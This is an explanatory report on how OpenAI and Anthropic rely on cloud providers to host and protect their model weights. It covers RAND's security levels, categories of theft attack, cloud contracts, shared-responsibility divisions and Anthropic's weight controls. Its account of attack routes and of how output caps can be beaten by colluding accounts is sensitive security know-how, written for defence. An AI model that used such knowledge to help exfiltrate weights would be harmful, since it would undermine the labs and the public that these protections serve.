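# How standalone AI labs depend on cloud providers for infrastructure and for the security of model weights

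## What are model weights, and what would it take to protect them?

Google is an integrated firm, which develops AI models and runs them mainly in data centres it controls. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone labs, AI developers that belong to no large technology company and rent most of their computing in data centres run by cloud providers. Some of these providers are large and general (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud), while others, such as CoreWeave, specialise in the hardware that AI needs. A standalone lab therefore keeps its most valuable asset, the weights of its models, largely on other firms' machines, and those firms help protect it.

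### Why a copy is enough

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned. A large language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by one big table of weights after another, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, reads the weights but doesn't change them.

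*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want a model's weights most. The weights hold the result of everything that went into training. Press and academic estimates put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Rebuilding such a model would mean finding the money, data and methods again, whereas a thief who copied the weights would need only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers. Nevo and colleagues estimated that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, and a skilled person might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

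The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Most of these, such as account checks, filters for dangerous requests, logs and the ability to cut a customer off, are separate from the weights and don't apply to a stolen copy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but the new owner can undo it, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights. Nor can a developer recall a leaked model. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked for good; their references are to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Published weights can't be recalled either, so there is no point in guarding copies of them, and everything that follows concerns closed models. Which closed models deserve heavy protection is still actively debated.

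The size of model weights helps the defender. The largest models already took up terabytes in 2024, and transferring that much data is slow and conspicuous. The know-how behind a model is much harder to contain, since an employee can pass on a training trick in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 companion study, treats that problem separately because nobody can lock up know-how as a single digital object.

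### Why there are so many copies

Training and inference make it impossible for a lab to keep its weights as a single copy in one vault, which would be fairly simple to protect. Both run on accelerators, chips designed for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A frontier model does not fit in the memory of a single accelerator, so engineers spread it over many, and in training over thousands that constantly exchange results. They also save the weights to disk at intervals during training, so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault.

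Inference adds more copies of the weights, because each group of accelerators that answers requests needs a full set in memory. A popular service runs many such groups, usually in several regions, which are clusters of data centres in one part of the world that a provider offers as a unit. Nevo and colleagues distinguish five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on the finished model, the lab's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Files left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep for a day are also a weakness, because the security team may not know they exist.

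Encryption can protect weights on a disk or in transit over a network, but chips ordinarily calculate on decrypted numbers, so a machine running the model holds the weights in readable form. On a rented machine, the lab's software often runs on top of a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer among customers and keeps them apart. This kind of separation can fail. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including weights.

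### Who might steal them, and how

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to reach model weights or get closer to them. Four of their nine categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords or keys, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it through a misconfiguration or a forgotten copy. A fifth is specific to AI and includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and querying a model many times to reconstruct or imitate it. The other four are eavesdropping and other access to supposedly closed networks; physical access, from a doctored USB stick in the car park to a military takeover; attacks through suppliers; and attacks on people, by bribery, extortion or a planted job applicant.

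*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, cites real cases for the vast majority of the attack methods it lists. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a bank in London. Hackers got into the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. In Chicago, robbers overpowered the guard at a data centre and carried off servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. Good defences against one category of attack do nothing against the others, so a lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

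The paper then defines five classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and matches a security level (SL) to each. It also gives experts' estimates of how likely each class is to succeed with each vector. The last column below gives the estimates for one vector, finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Chance of exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software |
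|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Up to 20% |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 20–40% |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | 60–80% |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | 60–80% |
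| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Over 80% |

An amateur, then, has less than a 20% chance of success, and a top state more than 80%. These are rounded expert judgements, not measured frequencies. They assume a single attempt on an average technology company with no more than SL1 protection. They also count any step that brings the attacker nearer to the weights as a success, so they do not mean that a top state has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model. The estimates date from 2024 and came with a warning that this vector could change very quickly. A year later, Thiergart cited someone who had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system.

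In these estimates, nine of the 38 attack vectors get the lowest score for amateurs, opportunists and criminal syndicates, but a higher one for at least one class of state attacker. (Nine is a count of the scores; the text gives eight.) Six of the nine are attacks on buildings, hardware or people: defeating electronic locks and cameras, opening up protected chips, armed break-in, military takeover, planting a recruit, and putting pressure on the organisation. In a rented data centre, the provider controls much of the defence against these six.

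### What each level asks for

Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that would roughly achieve it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as access controls, logs and multifactor login, with the weights mainly in the data centres of standard cloud providers. At SL2 the weights may be stored only on servers, never on laptops, and must be strongly encrypted and kept in guarded buildings. A lab that rents from a standard cloud provider automatically meets the building requirement, so renting is a cheap way for a small company to get decent protection. But SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, whom the authors call one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

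Renting machines starts to cause difficulty at SL3. Under RAND's (2024) detailed benchmark, weights in the cloud should be kept on a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard service, and on machines that no other organisation shares. The lab itself or a high-end security firm should handle physical security, not the owner of the building. No third-party service may have access to the weights. The benchmark's wording leaves unclear whether the company that owns the machines counts as a third party, which matters for a standalone lab because it rents them.

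SL3 also limits who can access the weights. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy them, and that even researchers with permission should work through interfaces that never show them the raw file. One such interface lets a researcher run any code next to the weights but caps the output, for instance at a gigabyte a month. At that rate, one account would need more than 80 years to extract a terabyte. But a thief could store each weight with less precision or take only part of the model, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. One account would then need about eight years. Fifty colluding accounts, the maximum RAND gives as an example, would need about two months, so the cap mainly protects against a single insider.

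At SL4, the critical points need hardware protections because software guarantees are no longer good enough. RAND calls for physical limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security, and confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated even while in use so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was valuable, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND adds that SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up, which a tenant cannot make alone.

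SL5 goes further, requiring networks that are isolated except where the model serves users, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, and eight independent layers of security. Nobody could achieve it in 2024. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and estimated that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that set out in 2025 to make the level available to American labs within three years. She expects this to require the labs, the big cloud companies and the government to work together. A narrower version may be closer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models that engineers could build today with proven technology, but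 with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are much narrower uses than a mass-market chatbot.

### Benchmarks, and the copies they cover

The levels have become a common shorthand, but Nevo and colleagues offer the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams to adapt, and state that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. No organization certifies labs at SL3 based on their report. In a separate study of how nuclear, chemical and health-care regulators enforce security, RAND found that a working regime needs capable institutions, requirements, verification and enforcement. The benchmarks could inform the requirements, but they don't provide the other three. A lab's claim to have reached a level is therefore only as credible as the evidence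 the lab provides.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the defences needed to hold off states. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most, and about whether output caps can work without severely limiting legitimate use. The class of attacker that SL4 refers to is therefore fairly clear, but the measures needed to stop it are much less certain.

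The framework's requirements apply to every copy of the weights, whoever owns the machine it is on. A lab that guards its training cluster well but keeps a less protected copy in a rented data centre is only as secure against theft as that copy. A standalone lab therefore has to meet the requirements for SL3 and above partly in buildings it does not own, with guards and technicians it does not employ. This raises the question of whether renting leaves the weights better or worse protected than they would be in the lab's own data centres. Renting also makes security spending hard to compare, because part of a standalone lab's cloud bill covers the provider's own security work (an embedded security cost), whereas Google pays for its guards and engineers directly.

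## Whose machines do OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run on?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on machines that several other firms own. By contract value, OpenAI's largest hosts are Oracle and Microsoft, and Anthropic's are Google, SpaceX and Amazon. Anthropic has also begun to lease whole data centres. Much of the promised capacity is still under construction, so the contracts better indicate where the weights will be in a few years than where they are today.

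The evidence is better for Anthropic, which had to describe its main computing contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a stock market listing. OpenAI has no public filing of this kind, so the sums for its contracts come from company statements and press reports, and many are upper limits.

### OpenAI's hosts

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies had an exclusive partnership from then until April 2026 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). OpenAI already had deals with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud before the exclusivity ended (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). When OpenAI planned to sell its products through AWS, Microsoft feared that this would breach the Azure contract, according to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI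 and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the new terms, which Microsoft also published. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products ship there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Apart from that, OpenAI may serve all its products through any provider. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

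The largest contract is Oracle's, worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027, for data centres of up to 4.5 gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one). It is part of Stargate, a data-centre project that began in 2025 with Oracle among its investors. The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, is nearly complete, and OpenAI trained its Astra model there, according to an Oracle statement reported in ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. Oracle is already handing over racks of Nvidia machines at the next site, in Shackelford County. Given the April terms, OpenAI may have to move a new model's weights at launch from the Oracle data centre where it trained the model to the Microsoft data centres that serve it first.

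*730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investor site, puts OpenAI's commitments at more than $730 billion as of 4 December. Three quarters of that is to Oracle and Microsoft, followed by Amazon, then CoreWeave and the chip designer Cerebras. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI added TensorWave, a small cloud company that will supply 457 megawatts of AMD accelerators over six years. These machines will be reserved for OpenAI and spread over several data centres, with the first due in the first half of 2027. It is uncertain whether OpenAI will use everything it has signed for. The German article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion, almost a fifth below plan.

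### Anthropic's hosts

Anthropic runs its models on three large clouds, several specialist providers and four families of chip. Amazon, its oldest large host, agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in the company. In April 2026 Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", but its contract with Google is larger than the one with Amazon and covers a shorter period.

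Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum payments Anthropic must make, according to an amended filing of 2 November. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The Google figure had been $114.5 billion a week earlier. Anthropic committed to $30 billion of Azure computing in November 2025, but the period for the minimum payments to Microsoft started only in November 2026.

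Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the machines. It can leave Google or Amazon only if the supplier fails to repair a material breach, and it can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft does not deliver. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* contrasts this with the contract for Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. If Anthropic became unhappy with how Google or Amazon protected its weights, it could move them out, but it would probably have to keep paying unless the weakness was a breach of contract.

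Besides these cloud contracts, Anthropic is renting sites built for it. Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of data centres with the cloud company Fluidstack in Texas and New York, due to open during 2026. In July 2026 it took a 20-year, $19 billion lease on a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, from the data-centre company TeraWulf, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data в Кентукки* (2026). Under a wider programme, called Anthropic Direct in its filing, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing from them, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Press descriptions of the programme as Anthropic setting up its own data centres therefore overstate its role. The investors Macquarie and GIC will also own and fund more American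 sites, for which Anthropic pays rent, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*.

Several companies can be involved in providing the machines that hold a lab's model weights. De Andres (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* that, at a site in Nueces County, Texas, Hut 8 is developing the data centre, Nvidia holds the lease, the cloud company Lambda supplies the computing and Anthropic rents it. Any of the four might employ people with a reason to enter the building.

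### The main contracts side by side

The Anthropic figures below come from the company's filings, as Tom's Hardware and Sean report them. Most of the OpenAI figures come from the German article. "Rival" means that the provider, or a company in the same corporate group, develops competing models.

| Lab | Provider | What runs there | Date | Announced size | Investor in the lab, or rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
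| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure | Inference, with new products first; managed model service | Partnership since 2019; current terms April 2026 | $250 billion | Both |
| OpenAI | Oracle (Stargate) | Training at Abilene; other uses unspecified | Project began 2025; main contract starts 2027 | About $300 billion, up to 4.5 GW | Investor in Stargate |
| OpenAI | AWS | Computing; OpenAI also planned to sell its products there | First deal before April 2026 | $38 billion, later raised by $100 billion | Both |
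| OpenAI | Google Cloud | Unspecified | Before April 2026 | Unspecified | Rival |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Unspecified | Three contracts by December 2026 | Up to $22.4 billion | Neither |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | Unspecified | Runs to 2028 | Over $20 billion | Neither, but OpenAI has lent it $1 billion |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | Unspecified | November 2026 | 457 MW over six years | Neither |
| Anthropic | AWS | Training and inference; managed model service (Bedrock) | April 2026, to 2036 | At least $110.0 billion, up to 5 GW | Both |
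| Anthropic | Google Cloud | Shared pool, on TPUs; managed model service | March 2026, to 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Both |
| Anthropic | Microsoft Azure | Shared pool; managed model service | November 2025, to 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | Both |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Shared pool | May to October 2026, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Rival, through xAI |
| Anthropic | Nscale | Shared pool | By September 2026, into 2033 | Up to $44.6 billion, 460 MW | Neither |
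| Anthropic | Lambda | Shared pool | By September 2026, into 2034 | About $41.3 billion | Neither |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | Custom-built sites for Anthropic's own workloads | November 2025 | $50 billion | Neither |

The rows do not add up to a reliable total. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed computing contracts, lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's own amended filing gives $895.4 billion for computing and infrastructure. Such totals differ partly because some deals are hard to classify. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay about $161.2 billion in rent for Google's TPU chips under leases with the chip company Broadcom, but an equipment lease does not establish whose building will house the equipment.

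"Shared pool" in the table refers to Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Its software assigns jobs to different chips at different providers, so outsiders can't say that one provider's machines train the models and another's serve them. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and paying customers at most 27%. Free users account for the rest. Protecting only the machines that serve customers would therefore leave most of the computing, and probably many copies of the weights, unprotected.

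Payments to Microsoft made up about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. This suggests that OpenAI ran inference mostly on Azure in the period the accounts cover, but the evidence is rough because the payments may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as charges for computing.

### Renting machines and selling through a provider

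A lab can work with a cloud provider in two ways, which differ in who runs the software that handles the weights. When a lab rents machines, its own engineers install the model and operate the serving software, the program that loads the weights into the accelerators, queues requests and returns answers. The provider supplies the building, the hardware and usually some of the underlying software. ChatGPT and the Claude app work this way. Their users are customers of the lab and never deal with the company that owns the machines.

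In a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the user is the cloud provider's customer and sends requests to the provider. Normally the provider also runs the serving software, on machines that its own staff administer, so the lab has to give it a copy of the model. The provider can instead forward requests to machines that the lab operates. A customer can't tell from the bill or the commercial terms which arrangement is in use.

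Cloud providers bill customers for Claude on these services, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, and such sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Revenue is a poor guide to how many copies of the weights the services use, but Anthropic could not withdraw from them without losing a large share of its revenue.

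Microsoft is more than an ordinary reseller of OpenAI's models. Its licence covers the models themselves, and until April 2026 it paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling them on Azure. Because Microsoft is licensed to run the models and sells them, it almost certainly holds the weights in its own right. If so, OpenAI's security against theft depends partly on how Microsoft protects its copy.

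### How many buildings hold the weights?

Labs do not publish the locations of their weights, so any count of those locations is an estimate. Running a model requires a full copy of its weights, so a provider that serves a model from a region must hold the weights in at least one building there. Providers serve popular models from many regions to reduce delays, keep the service running when one site fails, and meet the needs of customers whose data may not leave a country. If three providers each served a model from ten regions, its weights would be in at least 30 buildings.

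The true number of copies could be lower or higher. A provider may list a model in a region but send the requests elsewhere without saying so, which would make the list an overcount. But several data centres in one region may hold copies, and the lab's training and research sites add to the count. The contracts support the general picture. The sites they name are in Texas (Abilene and Nueces County), New York, Kentucky and West Virginia, where Nscale's data centre is under development. Some of these sites hold no weights yet. The Kentucky campus, for example, will not start operating until the second half of 2027.

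Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Few data centers house all four, so using them spreads its models across more sites. Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic bargaining power and protection against shortages, but it has to secure its weights on several kinds of hardware, under several companies' procedures.

### Hosts that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic's filing describes the large cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9% of it, by Bloomberg's calculation. According to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*, Amazon and Microsoft both joined the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. Microsoft had separately committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic. Both companies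 therefore own parts of both labs. The section on who pays for security covers how these investments offset the cloud bills.

The firms that own these machines also compete with the labs. Google's Gemini models have long competed with ChatGPT and Claude, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes how Microsoft has begun to compete as well. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, yet it lets Anthropic use up to $120.5 billion worth of its GPUs.

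In its filing, Anthropic warns that suppliers could put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about its operations in their competitive strategies. These are commercial worries about scarce chips and business information, and Anthropic does not claim that a host would steal weights. A host that did so would risk its fees, its investment and the trust of every other cloud customer. Still, a host that competes in AI has an obvious use for a rival's best model, unlike one that only rents out machines. Anthropic's "strategic business partners" have less formal power than their ownership might suggest, because they mostly hold shares without votes.

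### The developers that own most of their computing

Google, Meta and xAI run their frontier models mainly on machines they own, but they are still part of the market for rented computing. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and cloud capacity to OpenAI. SpaceX rents the kind of hardware xAI uses to a competitor, for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Meta buys computing from other companies under contracts that AIStockWire puts at $65.2 billion.

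Microsoft rents computing capacity to AI labs, but it also rents capacity from other cloud companies. It has committed more than $80 billion to these rentals, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Denar.mk's *Microsoft му врти грб на Oracle*. In October it told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents would arrive late. A lab's model on Azure may therefore run in a building that Microsoft rents and another company guards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether this happens with its weights.

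The difference between the two groups is large, though it is one of degree. Meta's outside contracts come to about 9% of OpenAI's in AIStockWire's count, and Google is not among the four largest buyers.

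## Which protections does the cloud provider supply, and which does the lab?

A cloud provider protects its buildings, its hardware and the software that runs the cloud. The lab protects whatever it installs there and decides who may use it. Providers publish this division as a shared responsibility model, and the division depends on the kind of service the lab buys.

### What the providers publish

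Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon is responsible for everything from the hypervisor and the host operating system down to the physical security of the buildings. A customer that rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the hypervisor creates on a physical one, manages the operating system inside it, the applications and the firewall rules. For storage services, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer still chooses the encryption options and decides who may read which files. The two share some tasks, such as security updates, which AWS installs on its hosts and the customer installs on its own operating systems and programs.

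Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave divide security responsibilities with their customers in much the same way. On Azure, the customer is always responsible for its data, endpoints (laptops, phones and other staff devices), accounts and access management. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, quotes Microsoft as taking responsibility for "physical hosts, networks, and data centers". Google Cloud takes on more duties when it supplies a platform for running applications than when it only rents out infrastructure, but the customer remains responsible for its data in both cases. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* assigns the physical, network, compute and platform layers to the company and the data, access, application and customer layers to the client.

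Dividing security tasks between the cloud provider and the lab does not guarantee a result. How well each must do its part, and who bears the loss after a theft, depends on their contract.

### How the line moves with the service

A lab can rent virtual machines, rent whole machines on which the provider runs no hypervisor, or use a managed service to run its model. The table shows who controls each layer. The last column applies when the provider runs the managed service's software itself.

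| Layer | Virtual machine | Whole machine | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and guards | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hardware supply and disposal | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None | Provider, if there is one |
| Operating system that runs the model software | Lab | Lab, or provider on some services | Provider |
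| Network | Provider runs it; lab sets its own rules | Provider runs it; lab sets its own rules | Provider |
| Storage encryption and keys | Provider's service; lab's rules or keys | Provider's service; lab's rules or keys | Provider |
| Identities and permissions | Lab, using the provider's software | Lab, using the provider's software | Provider |
| Code that handles the weights | Lab | Lab | Provider |
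| Staff laptops | Lab | Lab | Each company for its own staff |
| Monitoring | Both | Both | Mainly provider |

Renting a whole machine removes the risk that a hypervisor flaw exposes the weights to another customer on the same machine. It also meets RAND's SL3 requirement that no other organisation share the hardware. But each tenant gets more direct control of the hardware than on a shared machine. If a previous tenant altered the firmware, the change could still be there when the lab starts using the machine, unless the provider checks and restores the firmware between customers.

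Renting a whole machine does not always give the lab control of the operating system, either. CoreWeave makes the client responsible for the operating system on virtual servers. Elsewhere, the client is responsible only for the software inside its containers, which are packaged programs that share the host machine's operating system. This implies that CoreWeave manages that operating system.

The provider takes on the most responsibility in a managed model service. For AI services, Microsoft agrees to secure the infrastructure, the hosting of the model and the safeguards built into the platform, while the customer protects its own data and guards against malicious prompts. The customer is the company that uses the model, such as a bank that builds a product on it. The lab that made the model is a third party, and this division gives it no role. Any say it has over the protection of its weights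 comes from a separate agreement with the provider.

### The layers, from the building up

The provider, or the company that rents it the building, hires the guards and controls the doors and cameras. A lab can rarely inspect these itself. AWS expects customers to evaluate its controls through its compliance documentation, so a lab relies mostly on paperwork that AWS prepares for all its customers. If the guards are weak, an intruder could steal disks or attach a device to a running server, and the lab might notice only that a machine went offline. In a May 2025 report on its security, Anthropic gave office break-ins and the coercion of employees as examples of physical attacks, which is consistent with leaving the guarding of data centres to its hosts.

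The provider also buys the servers and disposes of broken ones. Someone who tampered with a component before delivery could use it to spy on the machine for years, and a lab that never opens the case can't check for tampering. Disposal is easier to make safe. Accelerator memory loses its contents without power, and an encrypted disk is useless to anyone who lacks the key, so the main danger is a discarded disk with unencrypted files on it.

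The cloud provider installs and updates firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine and runs its components. An attacker who replaces the firmware may be able to read everything that runs above it without the operating system detecting the change. The lab's best check is attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed proof of which software it is running. Attestation works only on chips that support it, and only if the lab's systems verify the proof before they release the weights.

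A lab cannot examine the provider's hypervisor, and a flaw there could let another customer on the same machine read the weights from memory.

The cloud provider owns the network's cables and switches and keeps customers' traffic apart, while the lab sets the rules for which of its machines may connect to each other and to the internet. The lab can test its rules but not the provider's equipment. A mistake in the rules might let anyone on the internet connect to a machine that stores the weights. If the lab doesn't encrypt the weights as they move from storage to the accelerators, a weakness in the equipment might let an eavesdropper record them.

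Encryption protects stored weights only if use of the keys is tightly restricted, because a storage service normally decrypts a file for any account with the right permissions. Providers offer key services that keep customers' keys in the provider's hardware. The lab can let the provider manage a key, write its own rules for who can use it, or encrypt files before uploading them and keep the key somewhere else. The lab can review its rules and the record of each use of a key, but it has to trust the provider's software to apply the rules.

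Similarly, the lab sets the permissions for who may do what, and the provider's software enforces them. The lab can list every permission it has granted, but the provider usually can't tell whether a broad one is deliberate, so it won't correct a mistake. One careless permission and one stolen login can be enough for an attacker to steal the weights, even if the provider's systems have no fault.

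The lab alone is responsible for its training and serving code, including the outside libraries it builds on. Malicious code there would already have permission to read the weights, so guards and encryption would not stop it. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code, requires additional reviews for some of those changes, and uses Claude to help review routine ones. Outside auditors and testers can examine this work if the lab invites them.

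The lab is also responsible for securing staff laptops, because only the lab can inspect them. An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop can act as that engineer, and the provider sees what looks like a genuine login.

The provider monitors who enters the data center and which servers technicians repair, while the lab monitors what its accounts and programs are doing. Cloud customers can usually get a log of the commands issued under their accounts, but they don't usually receive door records or maintenance histories. Both may therefore miss an attack that leaves only a faint trace on each side.

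### Controls that come from the lab

The cloud provider supplies some of the security. Anthropic acknowledged in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that AI labs already benefited from some software-security standards because their cloud providers applied them. Renting from a cloud provider also meets RAND's SL2 requirement for guarded buildings.

Anthropic itself sets up the controls it presents as its notable protections for model weights. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten, none of which concerns data-centre buildings, servers or firmware. The ten controls protect models under its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of weight protections that Anthropic committed to for more capable models and activated in May 2025.

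The first is a limit on how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. Weights are so much larger than the text a machine sends to users that a limit users never notice can greatly slow a thief. Copying a two-terabyte file takes less than half an hour at ten gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. (These speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic has not given its own.) RAND advises assuming that a useful copy could be ten times smaller, which would cut the 18 days to less than two, so the limit needs an alarm that someone acts on quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but expected them to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its system. Setting the limits had also forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it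 detect attacks. It said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

The second protection is two-person approval. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires after a limited time. An attacker who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights, though two employees working together could still get around the control. Anthropic argued in 2023 that every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models should work this way, and that nobody should have permanent access to the critical ones.

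Three controls cover staff and their devices. Only approved programs can run on employees' machines, only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and employees log in with hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages. In a 2025 report, Anthropic credited its device software with blocking "less sophisticated malware", so it does not expect this layer to stop every attacker.

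Four more controls limit what an attacker could do with a stolen login or access to one system. Anthropic blocks the writing of weights to storage outside its own perimeter, makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, separates more sensitive networks from less sensitive ones, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the login is valid. The last of the ten controls is central logging, with automated searches for unusual activity.

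The lab chooses and operates these controls, but some depend on the provider's software. For instance, Anthropic enforces its storage restrictions through policy tools built into the cloud. An attacker who controlled those tools could ignore the policies, so strong controls at the lab don't make up for a compromised provider.

The lab is also responsible for vetting its staff. AWS trains its own employees and leaves customers to train theirs, and a provider has no say in whom a lab hires. Vetting is particularly important because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines to include anyone who can request access to the systems that process weights.

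Outsiders can check very little of this. For public safety reasons, Anthropic withheld part of its description of two-person approval in February. In August, it listed the same ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic also warned in August that weights become harder to protect as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security maturity.

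### Following one checkpoint

Suppose a lab trains a model on rented machines and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one point in training. It then moves the checkpoint through the usual stages to its customers.

On the training cluster, the weights are unencrypted in the memory of many accelerators. The training program writes each accelerator's share to disk as one part of a large file. A lab engineer with administrator rights could copy these parts, and so could malicious code inside the training program. The provider's technicians have physical access to the machines, and its administrators control the layers under the lab's software, so in principle they could copy the weights too.

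The program then sends the parts to the provider's storage service, which encrypts them. If the lab uses the provider's key service with its own rules, the key is in the provider's hardware, but only accounts the lab has chosen can use it. To copy the file, someone needs permission to read it and to use the key. At Anthropic, that person would also need a colleague's approval, an approved device and an approved network location. Provider staff would have to get around the key service's safeguards. If the lab had encrypted the checkpoint before uploading it and kept the key elsewhere, a provider employee who copied the stored file would get only unreadable data.

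An inference machine has to fetch the weights each time it starts. Machines restart at all hours, so requiring two people to approve every restart would be impractical. Instead, the lab gives each machine an identity with permission to read the weights file and use the key. The lab still sets the rules for using the key, but the machine decrypts the weights and loads them into its accelerators. The people who could copy the weights on the training cluster could also copy them here, and an attacker who took over the serving program would gain its permissions without needing anyone's approval. At this stage the lab relies mainly on reviewing the code that runs on the machine and limiting outgoing data.

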